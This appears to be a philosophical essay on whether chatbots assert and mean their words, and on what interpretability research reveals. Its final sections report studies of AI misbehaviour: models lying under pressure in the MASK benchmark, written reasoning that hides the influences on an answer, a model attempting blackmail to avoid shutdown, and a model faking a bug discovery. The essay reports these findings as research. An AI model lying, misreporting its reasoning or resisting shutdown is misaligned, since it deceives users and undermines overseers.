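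If we replaced "ought to" with "usually do", the rules would only describe a pattern, and the woman who mistook Tibby for a tiger would be unusual rather than wrong. The "ought" also explains why people correct one another even when they have understood. If a German speaker pronounces "tiger" as "teeger", an English listener knows which animal he means but may still tell him how to pronounce it.

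People who correct each other need to share most of their rules. Someone who thinks the animal is a leopard can point out that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. "This is not a tiger, it's a gazelle" would be an odd correction, and Schlangen finds "This is not a tiger, it's a refrigerator" far too odd, because we can hardly believe that anyone could be so wrong.

Developers train an image captioning program on a much simpler rule, from certain visual features straight to the words "there is a tiger". Schlangen calls following such a rule accurately norm conformance. He contrasts this with norm participation, which means treating rules as reasons that one can give, ask for and dispute. A participant can question whether a rule applies ("That's only Tibby") or whether it has any authority ("Says who?"). Norm participation requires more than DeVault and colleagues' condition D2, which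 requires a system to reconcile what people tell it with its own beliefs but not to be able to defend or dispute a rule.

Schlangen responds to the objection that a sufficiently accurate program would never need correcting, so nobody could tell whether it was participating or only conforming. Schlangen argues that this assumes there is one correct set of rules and that the training data contain it. That may be nearly true for the word "tiger", but it is not true for "weed" or "tomato".

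### Repair and a lawsuit about tomatoes

Schlangen's evidence that people participate in norms comes largely from repair, the fixing of problems of speaking, hearing or understanding in conversation. He cites a 1986 study by Roberta Golinkoff in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged 12 to 18 months led to repair. In a 2015 comparison of several languages by Mark Dingemanse and colleagues, someone attempted a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. In studies of people working on a task together, between 4% and 5.8% of turns contained a request for clarification.

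These figures show that people constantly check whether they have understood one another. They are weaker evidence that people treat rules of usage as reasons, because someone who says "What?" on a bad telephone line is not questioning any rule, and neither is a parent who only wants to know which toy a child is asking for. If the parent supplies the right word, the exchange fits Schlangen's account better, since the child learns how she ought to have asked. Schlangen says that people rarely discuss the rules openly.

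In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables. The tariff of the time taxed imported vegetables but not fruit. The Nix family, who imported tomatoes, had paid the tax under protest and sued the customs collector, Hedden, to recover it. Their lawyers read out dictionary definitions of "fruit", and the collector's lawyers replied with definitions of vegetables such as "pea" and "cucumber". The court accepted that a tomato is botanically a fruit, but ruled that tomatoes were vegetables under the tariff because people ordinarily call them that and eat them with dinner rather than for dessert.

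Schlangen describes the tomato ruling as a choice between a rule that fits biological beliefs and one that fits ordinary usage. Everyone in the courtroom knew which objects the case concerned. Examining a tomato more closely could not have settled it, whereas a botanist can examine a tree to settle whether it is an elm. The botanists' expertise did not decide the case, although "fruit" kept its botanical meaning for them after the ruling.

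### What current chatbots can do

In 2022, Schlangen concluded that language technology was capable only of conformance. His examples were captioning programs and the text-only model GPT-3. He suggested that a system would come closer to meaningful language use if it maintained a coherent system of norms, used them to explain itself and reacted to corrections.

Chatbots can now give reasons and answer challenges, at least on the surface. If a user says that a photograph shows a leopard, a chatbot that accepts images can object that the animal has stripes. If she insists that a tomato is a vegetable, it can explain how cooks and botanists differ, and it can argue either side of *Nix v. Hedden* at length. Other parts of Schlangen's verdict depend less on what a system can output than on its standing among the people who use the language.

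| Part of norm participation | Ability or standing? | Current chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons when challenged | Ability | They do, though the reasons may not be what produced the answer |
| Accepting correction | Ability | They often do within a conversation, sometimes too readily |
| Disputing a rule | Ability | They can produce arguments for and against it |
| Bearing the consequences of a mistake | Standing | They do not; a person or company may |
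| Having a say in what the rule should be | Standing | People may listen to them but do not have to |

Giving a reason is also different from having one. When Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it supported its answer with quotations, as a participant should, but it had made them up. Experiments can test how well chatbots' reasons and corrections hold up, but even perfect results would not give a chatbot standing. A chatbot could have written an excellent brief for the Nix family, but it could not have paid the tax, sued or lost the case.

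Schlangen himself has put more weight on standing since 2022. *On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen, 2023) distinguishes two ways of taking a system's response. Someone testing the system treats the response as a symptom of what is going on inside it. In ordinary life, we treat the response as a signal that someone offers us and will stand behind. If a bank's computer refuses a loan, the customer wants to know why, and who takes responsibility if the reasons are bad. Schlangen thinks a system might be able to supply the reasons, but doubts that there can be commitment without human involvement.

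By 2025, Schlangen had turned this doubt into an argument that language models do not assert, because assertion requires personhood and they are not persons. He lists many differences between a person and a chatbot. A chatbot can be backed up and restored, for instance, and a company owns it. The most important difference for his argument is that a person has reasons to care for herself, so others can sanction her.

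Schlangen also sets out the argument in reverse. If assertion requires personhood and language models assert, then language models are persons. Cappelen and Dever, who think it obvious that Claude answers questions, could accept that conclusion or deny that assertion requires personhood. To choose between these positions, we need to know whether assertion requires that others can sanction the speaker.

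### Whether an asserter needs something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for being able to assert. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that it is their job to represent how things are. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn argue that a model trained only to predict text does not meet the requirement of a descriptive function. Further training for correctness may give its outputs such a function, so many current chatbots may pass this part of the test. But Butlin and Viebahn think that even these systems lack the capacity to be sanctioned. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

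1. Assertion is a social practice with norms, and people enforce the norms by sanctioning those who break them.
2. The typical sanction for a bad assertion is a loss of credibility. It may work only if hearers keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her.
3. Users can mark a chatbot down and developers can retrain it, but nothing is good or bad for a system that has no interests of its own.
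4. Therefore, nobody can sanction a chatbot in this way, and it cannot assert anything.

One obvious objection is that some people assert things when they have nothing left to lose. A dying man who names his murderer surely asserts something, although nobody could punish him for lying. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that they require only a general capacity to be sanctioned. The dying man has interests and has spent his life among people who could hold him to his word, and he just happens to be out of their reach now. This answer is reasonable, but it resembles what people say about sleep talkers, whose words get their meaning from the rest of their lives. It shows that the practice of assertion depends on sanctions, but leaves it less clear that every participant must be open to them.

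The claim that nothing is bad for a chatbot is also open to dispute. Imagine a program that negotiates the price of a used car by email. If it misstates the car's mileage and the buyer stops believing its messages, it will fail to sell the car. A program that kept track of this and became more careful would seem to be responding to a loss of credibility. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that this failure isn't bad for the program, just as a flat battery isn't bad for the car. Whether machines can assert would then depend on what it takes to have interests, a question about welfare that seems to have little to do with what words like "mileage" mean.

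Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong arguments both for and against the view that chatbots can make assertions, and they seek a middle position. They call chatbots "proto-asserters", partly by analogy with young children, who make statements before anyone can fully hold them to account. The term suits chatbots, which have some features of an asserter but lack others. However, children normally become full participants because the adults around them gradually expect more of them, and it is unclear what the corresponding process would be for a chatbot.

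If chatbots cannot assert, this may also affect their users. Ben can refer people who doubt him to Anna, but someone who repeats a chatbot's claim may have nobody to refer them to. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) follows Brandom in arguing that if machines cannot be responsible, this limits when their outputs can be reasons for belief. A thermometer seems to be a counterexample, since it gives us a good reason to believe that a room is cold without being responsible for anything. But we trust a thermometer because someone has tested it for one kind of measurement, whereas a chatbot's reliability varies by subject.

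Schlangen doubts that adding references to a chatbot's claims would help, because the references are as unreliable as the claims. That is true if the user only reads the reference. If she opens it and finds a real page by an identifiable author, she can refer anyone who doubts the claim to that author. Lawyers already have to find and read a case before citing it. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by anotherpanacea, discusses a lawyer called Lee, who relied in a brief on a case that a chatbot had made up. A court could discipline her because she had this duty, but the chatbot had no such duty and no licence that could be taken away.

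A person who asks a question or makes a guess means something without asserting it. Unless other kinds of meaning depend on assertion, as Brandom thinks, a chatbot could therefore mean what it says even if Butlin and Viebahn are right that chatbots do not assert anything.

### Speaking for someone else

A machine that cannot make commitments of its own might still speak for someone who can. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, divides the role of a human speaker into producing the words and being accountable for them. When a navigation system gives directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, probably no engineer has thought of that route, so the system is the source of the words. But Nickel thinks it would be absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion or a promise, so responsibility must lie with a person, a company, or nobody.

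Nickel compares the system to Lisa, an eight-year-old whose father, Bart, sends her to buy a bag of flour. Lisa chooses the brand and talks to the shopkeeper, but Bart answers for the purchase. Similarly, a company can speak through a machine, which Nickel calls proxy speech. He says such speech can be insincere in a way, even though the machine itself conceals nothing. An example is a navigation system that claims to show the fastest route but sends drivers past a coffee retailer's shops because the retailer paid engineers to make it do so.

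Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, object that Nickel never makes clear whether machines perform speech acts, since he says only that they meet his conditions to some degree. They try to give a definite answer, starting with the case of a human proxy. A clerk who writes to a taxpayer on behalf of the State of Missouri need not care whether the taxpayer believes the letter, let alone have the full set of intentions that Grice required. The letter still contains assertions and a warning, because the clerk has the authority to write it and its contents fall within the state's existing commitments.

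Green and Michel describe two imaginary machines in a German district. Traffic I photographs speeding cars and sends their drivers a letter demanding €50. It conveys information, but they doubt that it asserts anything, because it has no internal representation of what it is trying to achieve. RobotCop patrols the road, questions drivers about their reasons for speeding and decides between a warning and a fine of up to €20. Green and Michel argue that the best explanation of its conduct would attribute beliefs and objectives to it, and that it could therefore perform speech acts on behalf of the police. They conclude that such machines are technologically possible, but do not claim that anyone has built one.

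This works well for speeding tickets because traffic law settles what the police may demand before RobotCop speaks. It works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer has taken no position on most of what users ask about. If the same model tells one student that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and another that he did not, the company has hardly committed itself to both claims.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr raises a related objection. He imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home. It tells its owner, who lives in Amsterdam, that a film starts at eight, but that is the time in Hong Kong. Löhr argues that speakers owe the truth to the particular person they are addressing, so the owner is entitled to an apology from someone. Amazon can say that the product is not defective and only needs time to learn, and no engineer could have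 predicted the remark. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our notion of responsibility to chatbots or say that they do not really speak, which would leave us with no words for what they do.

Löhr overstates the dilemma. We can describe Alexa's remark as a false sentence about a film without deciding whether Alexa asserted it. A company's lack of control also does not settle whether it is responsible, because employers often have to answer for staff mistakes they could not have predicted. Nickel had already suggested that laws and institutions would partly determine on whose behalf a computer speaks. He imagined an airline whose dialogue system sells tickets at outdated prices. The airline then claims that the sales are not binding because they do not reflect its intentions.

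### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A real airline tried a similar defence eleven years later. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. Moffatt paid the normal fare and applied in time, but the airline refused. Its actual policy, on a page the chatbot's answer linked to, did not allow applications after the journey.

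Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. In February 2024, it found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

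To reach this decision, the tribunal had to compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy. It read the answer as any customer would and found it misleading, without asking what the chatbot had intended. It also could not have examined how the chatbot produced its wording, because Air Canada provided no information about the kind of system it was. We therefore don't know whether the chatbot used a language model. The tribunal judged the answer by ordinary English and the airline's actual rules, and Air Canada could not have avoided this standard by showing that the program used "already travelled" in some private sense.

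The decision does not support the idea that the chatbot meant anything, because the tribunal could have held the airline liable whether or not it did. If an employee had typed the same answer, the tribunal could have read it the same way and reached the same result, and the employee would presumably have meant it. The result could also have been the same if a web designer had put the sentence on an ordinary page by mistake, although the page would have meant nothing by it.

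No one at the airline seems to have meant what the answer said either, since it contradicted the airline's own policy. This makes the case hard for Green and Michel to explain, because their proxies speak for a company only within its existing commitments. It fits Nickel's proposal better, because an institution decided who had to answer for the words. The tribunal also partly closed Löhr's gap by finding that Air Canada owed a duty of care to this particular customer. But the chatbot's answer was about the airline's own fares, so the decision does not settle who, if anyone, would owe a student an apology for a false answer about *Hamlet*.

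Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still call the meaning the tribunal found in the chatbot's answer ersatz. But neither Moffatt nor Air Canada was free to stop pretending that the answer had meaning, and the airline had to pay because of its content.

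## What a system's internal representations can show

The tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case never found out how Air Canada's chatbot had produced its answer. Researchers with access to a model's internals can often find out more. They can record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and look for patterns that carry information about a passage's language, an object's shape or a sentence's truth.

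### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small program that reads a property off a model's activations. To build a probe for Spanish, researchers run the model on many Spanish and French passages, record the vector h that it computes at a chosen point in each, and label each vector with the language. Training then finds a list of weights w and a number b for which

score = w · h + b

is positive for the Spanish passages and negative for the French ones. If the probe also sorts new passages correctly, the activations carry information about the language.

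The model may not use this information, though. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child does not use her bones to answer when someone asks how old she is. Researchers therefore also change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. To find out whether the model had identified the animal, they looked for a pattern in its activations that they could associate with "spider".

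They found such patterns with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It calculates how a small change in a vector h in the middle of the model would change the vectors at its end, and averages this effect over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_end / ∂h.

At its last step, the model scores each token using that token's own list of numbers. Multiplying the list for "spider" by J gives a vector, v_spider. The more of this vector h contains, the more likely the model generally is to output "spider", either immediately or later.

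If h contains an amount c_spider of the spider vector and c_ant of the ant vector, researchers can exchange the two amounts:

new h = h + (c_spider − c_ant) × (v_ant − v_spider).

If the amounts were, for example, 3 for spider and 0.5 for ant, this would add 2.5 of the ant vector, remove 2.5 of the spider vector and leave the rest of h unchanged. After the swap, Claude answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

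The spider vector might already have contained a trace of the answer "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also tried exchanging the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. On 50 two-step questions, the exchange produced the answer that matched a randomly chosen replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

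Another of their experiments shows why reading a state is not enough to tell whether it determines the answer. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or detect whether the passage switched languages partway through. They could read "Spanish" off the activations in all four tasks. When they replaced the representation of Spanish with that of French, Claude named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages. A probe would have found the same information in every task, although that particular representation determined the answer in only two.

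### Ninety-seven squares out of a hundred

Suppose researchers build a probe for "square" in a model that accepts images, and the probe's classifications match those of competent speakers on 97 of 100 shapes. Suppose also that changing the internal state the probe measures changes which shapes the model labels "square". The researchers have then found a state that carries information about squares and that the model uses. This may not be enough to show that the state is the model's meaning for "square".

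The other three shapes show why the researchers shouldn't treat the model's internal state as the word's meaning. Even a good probe may have misread the model. The model may have mistaken a slightly oblong rectangle for a square. Or the speakers may have made a mistake, which a ruler could reveal. To decide between these explanations, the researchers need to know what counts as a square, and they can't learn that from the probe or the state it reads. If the state were the meaning, the model could not be wrong about the rectangle, and retraining the model would only give the word a new meaning, as with COREF's classifier.

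The researchers also relied on the public meaning of "square" to build the probe, because people had to label the shapes. The Jacobian lens doesn't require such labels, but its vectors are still named with public words. Gurnee and colleagues use "spider vector" for the one that tends to make the model output "spider", and we take it to concern spiders because that is what the English word means.

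Representations can still explain how a system applies a word and how well it understands that word. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One model associates "door" with slamming, and the other associates it with Benny. The word has the same public meaning in both outputs, but the second model understands it less well and will make mistakes in other sentences about Benny, such as one where he orders lunch. Researchers could discover this by examining the mechanism before the model made a mistake.

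Researchers can also suppress a kind of representation to find out which abilities depend on it. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active lens vectors across a wide band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and use the words for animals and countries fluently, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

### Meaning as a word's role among other words

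An internalist will object that this assumes the standard for "square" lies outside the system. According to what philosophers call conceptual role semantics, a word may get its meaning from its connections with the system's other words and concepts. Piantadosi and Hill defend a version of this view for language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). Søgaard quotes their claim that many terms that are meaningful to us "have no discernible referent at all". For example, we can easily explain how "however" connects two sentences, even though it is hard to find an object it stands for.

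On this view, the relations between a model's vectors give its words meaning and are not merely evidence of what it understands. This would explain why a system trained on text can be so good at drawing inferences, such as that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle. It would also mean that at least some of the system's words could have meaning without pictures or sensors.

The view is most convincing for logical words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who reject it, consider the rules that logic students learn for "and". From "A" and "B" together, one may infer "A and B". From "A and B", one may infer "A" and one may infer "B". According to many supporters of conceptual role semantics, someone means *and* by a word if she is disposed to follow these rules when using it. If they are right, a chatbot that reliably follows the rules for a word also means *and* by it.

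Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the same structure fits many subject matters. An AND-gate, for example, is an electronic component whose output is 1 only if both its inputs are 1. This pattern doesn't determine whether 1 stands for a high voltage, a bright light or a true sentence. It doesn't even determine that the gate computes "and" if we are free to interpret the numbers. If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the output is false only when both inputs are false, which is how "or" works.

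This is a good objection to the idea that structure alone gives words their meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and conclude that a chatbot's "and" is meaningless, since it joins strings that express no propositions. But if "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its public meaning in a chatbot's output because of the history of its words, then the chatbot's "and" can join sentences that express propositions. The internalist can't easily use this reply, because it appeals to facts outside the system.

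Internalists also have to explain how Burge's patient and his doctor could disagree about arthritis. If every connection with other concepts helps determine a word's meaning, the patient and doctor meant different things by "arthritis". If only some connections count, something has to determine which ones, and the obvious candidate is the community's practice. The role a word plays in someone's thinking is therefore a better guide to how she understands it than to what it publicly means.

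### What connects a vector to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the vectors in a language model could be about anything outside the model. This is a modern version of the problem Harnad illustrated with his Chinese dictionary. They distinguish five things researchers have called grounding. Four of these connect a representation with perception and action, with other representations, with a conversational partner's understanding, or with a body of knowledge. The fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation with the thing it represents, and they argue that this is the central issue.

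Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite the vector grounding problem to support their claim that chatbots' output is meaningless. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves think that some language models, particularly those trained further on human feedback, can overcome the problem because they have the right causal and historical relations to the world. For example, if raters prefer the answer "Madrid" because Madrid is the capital of Spain, that fact helps determine which internal states survive training. Those states could then have the function of carrying information about Spain, much as the beaver's slap has the function of warning of danger.

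"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that pictures and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. This fits the case of Izzy, who could talk about Peano from his chamber with only a screen. Raters sometimes reward answers that merely sound true, so the internal states that survive training may have the function of tracking what raters find convincing.

Schüle and Søgaard also question whether feedback makes such a difference. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) thinks that feedback mostly controls the output without much altering the internal representations, and points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. Søgaard's objection is more fundamental. If a model already conversed so well that feedback left every weight unchanged, the original and the chatbot would be identical. Yet if feedback is what makes words refer,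 only the chatbot's words would refer. If people then copied both models and shared them online, whether a copy's words referred would depend on which model it came from.

Søgaard finds this absurd. Externalists already accept a similar result for the identical models on Earth and Twin Earth. But those models learned from texts about different liquids, while Søgaard's two models learned from the same texts. It is easier to hold that both models' words refer, because of the texts they share.

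He sorts the views in this debate into five standard positions and adds a sixth, his own.

| Position | Do relations among words give them meaning? | Do the words refer to things in the world? | Defenders, according to Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the world's | Søgaard in earlier work |
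| 4 | Yes | Yes, because of chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
| 5 | Yes | Only if the model has learned from human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| 6 | Yes | Yes, because of both structure and chains | Søgaard |

His case for internal structure rests partly on translation. Researchers can measure how similar two words' vectors are by the angle between them. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for "dog" and "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and "car", and 0.2 for "cat" and "car". If the similarities among "Hund", "Katze" and "Auto" in a German model are nearly the same, a researcher can guess which German word goes with which English one. With tens of thousands of words, the patterns are often similar enough for a program to extract a dictionary without any examples of correct translations. Researchers have also aligned language models' vectors with those of image models.

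In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to this kind of argument. Any collection with enough members can be arranged to fit any structure, so we learn very little about the world from the fact that some arrangement of its members fits a model. Søgaard replies that the researchers are not free to choose the arrangement, because the model itself uses the similarities between its vectors and many of the relations have a recognisable interpretation, such as distance in space.

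This answers the charge that the match is trivial, but the match may still connect the model only with other representations. A program could pair "dog" with "Hund" even if neither word had any link to dogs, and a second dictionary would hardly help Harnad's learner. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing weak reference, to things as some other system represents them, from strong reference, to the things themselves. He claims good evidence only for weak reference. We also could not distinguish H₂O from XYZ by structure if the texts about them were alike, which is one reason to include chains of communication, as Søgaard does.

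He objects mainly that relying on chains alone would be too permissive, because it would credit a model with understanding even if the model had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. His broad use of "semantics" is a problem here because it covers both producing meaningful output and understanding words. An externalist can accept that such a model understands almost nothing and still hold that any English words it repeats have their public meaning.

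### When a state counts as a belief

Internal states bear most directly on sincerity. A chatbot that outputs "Istanbul is the capital of Turkey" may be mistaken or insincere. To tell which, we need to know what it takes to be true, if anything.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). For a state that seems to represent a sentence as true, they amount to the following:

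- Accuracy: the state should usually be right about matters on which the model has good information.
- Coherence: if it marks "Ankara is the capital of Turkey" as true, it should mark the denial of that sentence as false.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state should mark truth in different subjects, so that a probe trained on capitals also works on chemistry.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in deciding what to output.

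Probes can look successful and still fail some of these tests. In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that others had trained to separate true sentences from false ones. The probes often failed when the sentences contained "not". They had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples. Even a probe that passed the tests of accuracy, coherence and uniformity could be reading something the model does not use, so the fourth criterion requires an intervention.

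The criteria do not require consciousness, and a critic may doubt that they are enough for belief. To judge sincerity, however, we need at least a state that can conflict with what the system says and that has its own effects. The lying shopkeeper has such a state, since he knows where to find the three items in the back room.

### Statements made under pressure

Researchers can also look for such conflicts without opening the model. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compared what models said under pressure with what they said without it. Their test contains 1,500 examples, each built around a claim whose truth is known, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. It works in three steps:

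1. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. It might, for instance, ask for a press statement on behalf of an organisation that would prefer another figure.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, two further questions check whether related answers fit. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another language model works out which version of the claim each response expresses. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

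*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses the benchmark, describes six forms of this pressure. In one, the model has already stated a falsehood and must either maintain or retract it. In another, the model receives facts privately along with encouragement to tell the user something else.

The share of lies varied widely among 30 models. It was 63% for Grok 2, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. Larger models usually had more accurate beliefs, but they were no more honest about them. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

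Ren and colleagues calculate honesty as one minus the share of lies, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question, or had no consistent belief, in at least 27% of them. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

The benchmark bears on whether a system takes what it says to be true. It assumes the responses have their public meaning, since otherwise nobody could tell that one contradicts another. It does not measure whether the model intends to mislead anyone. Ren and colleagues count that intent as part of lying, but they built it into the prompts instead of testing for it.

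Role play thus remains a rival explanation. A model that writes a false press statement on request may be producing what a press officer would write, just as the Oxfordian tutor's denial about *Hamlet* followed from its instructions. Ren and colleagues excluded obviously fictional requests for this reason. A human press officer could not excuse a lie by saying that she was playing her part, but she has beliefs and aims outside the job. A model may not, since its neutral answers might come from another role, that of a helpful assistant.

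To check their results, the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked it about its earlier statement. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the labels, but it doesn't show that the model had registered the falsehood when it made the statement. It could have compared the statement with the facts only afterwards, as any informed reader could.

They also tried to make models more honest by changing their activations. They took the difference between a model's activations under instructions to be honest and under instructions to be dishonest, then trained the model to shift its activations in the honest direction. This raised the honesty scores of two small Llama models by 6.6% and 13.1%, while telling the same models to be honest raised them by 12.2% and 8.8%, respectively. The change in activations evidently affected what the models said, but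 it may have made them more cautious or cooperative without making their statements depend more closely on their beliefs.

### Reporting an injected thought

A chatbot can produce sentences about its own states, such as "I was thinking of Madrid", but these may only repeat what people usually say about their thoughts. To find out whether they do, researchers need to know what state the system is in before they ask about it.

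In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether a model could detect a state he had put there himself. He recorded the pattern of activation for a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one trial, he used a pattern derived from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought about loudness or shouting. At the best settings, this model detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, but it almost never reported a thought when he had injected nothing.

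In another experiment, which bears more directly on intention, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word suited the conversation.

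Gurnee and colleagues repeated the first kind of test with a lens vector. When they injected the vector for "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the question, the model output the word only at the point in its reply where it named its thought. It named the injected concept in most trials. However, the researchers had started its reply for it with a claim to have detected a thought, so this version tested only whether it could name one. With nothing injected, its most likely answer was "elephant". That word had already appeared among the lens readings for the question, so the answer was not pure invention.

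These experiments show that some of a model's reports about itself depend on the states they describe. They help answer whether such reports can be sincere, but only for a narrow kind of report. The injected pattern is unusually strong and out of place, so the model may detect the disturbance without being able to observe its thoughts in general. The results with "bread" do not show that the model originally intended to communicate anything, because representing bread is not the same as intending to tell someone about it.

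### Written reasoning

The reasoning that many chatbots write out would be an easy way to learn what they took to be true if it reported what actually led to their answers. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned this influence. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

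A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of calculations inside the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, the model instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

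Written reasoning can help produce a model's answer and still leave out something important, such as the professor's remark. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing lens vectors harmed Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. They think the written steps hold results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

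Sometimes the text does describe a state that affects the model's behaviour. In another test by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude ran an office's email and learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut Claude down that day. In 71% of runs, its reasoning described the situation as a test. The researchers then removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". Mentions of a test fell to 3% of runs, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The fall in mentions proves little by itself, since removing those vectors may only make the words harder to produce. But the rise in blackmail attempts suggests that Claude had held back partly because it recognised the test. It also had other reasons, since it still refused in most runs, often on the ground that blackmail is wrong.

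This research bears on whether a system is sincere about its own reasons. A system can omit an influence from its stated reasoning without being insincere, because the mechanism that writes the reasoning may have no access to that influence. People also overlook influences on their decisions. To call the omission a lie, we would need evidence that the model could have reported the influence but gave a different account.

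### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues' lens offers a way to look for such evidence. It identifies concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so. They call this part of the model's activity the J-space. It usually contains about 25 active vectors at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, so most of what the model computes lies outside it.

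In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and when the researchers replaced this with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then took the activation patterns for various concepts and split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%, although it made up about 93% of the pattern. What a model can report seems to depend on a small part of what it represents.

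The authors compare this with the global workspace theory of the human brain, which holds that we can report information and reason with it once the brain makes it widely available. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, following several exchanges with Lindsey while Anthropic was still revising its report. Most of the results concern Anthropic's models, but outside researchers can already inspect lens readings for some open models.

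Some readings look like unspoken objections. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 questions with no accepted right answer, such as whether it preferred better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then began its reply with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When the researchers began a reply with a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, the model nearly always corrected the error or stopped.

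The animal welfare case resembles the shopkeeper who says one thing and thinks another. In a similar case, a model that could not find a bug in some software decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" before the model wrote any word about deception. But a list of words does not show how the concepts are related. "Fake" might be part of an intention to deceive, or part of a plain description of the bug. "BUT" might mark a departure from the model's usual answer, without any belief that the answer is wrong.

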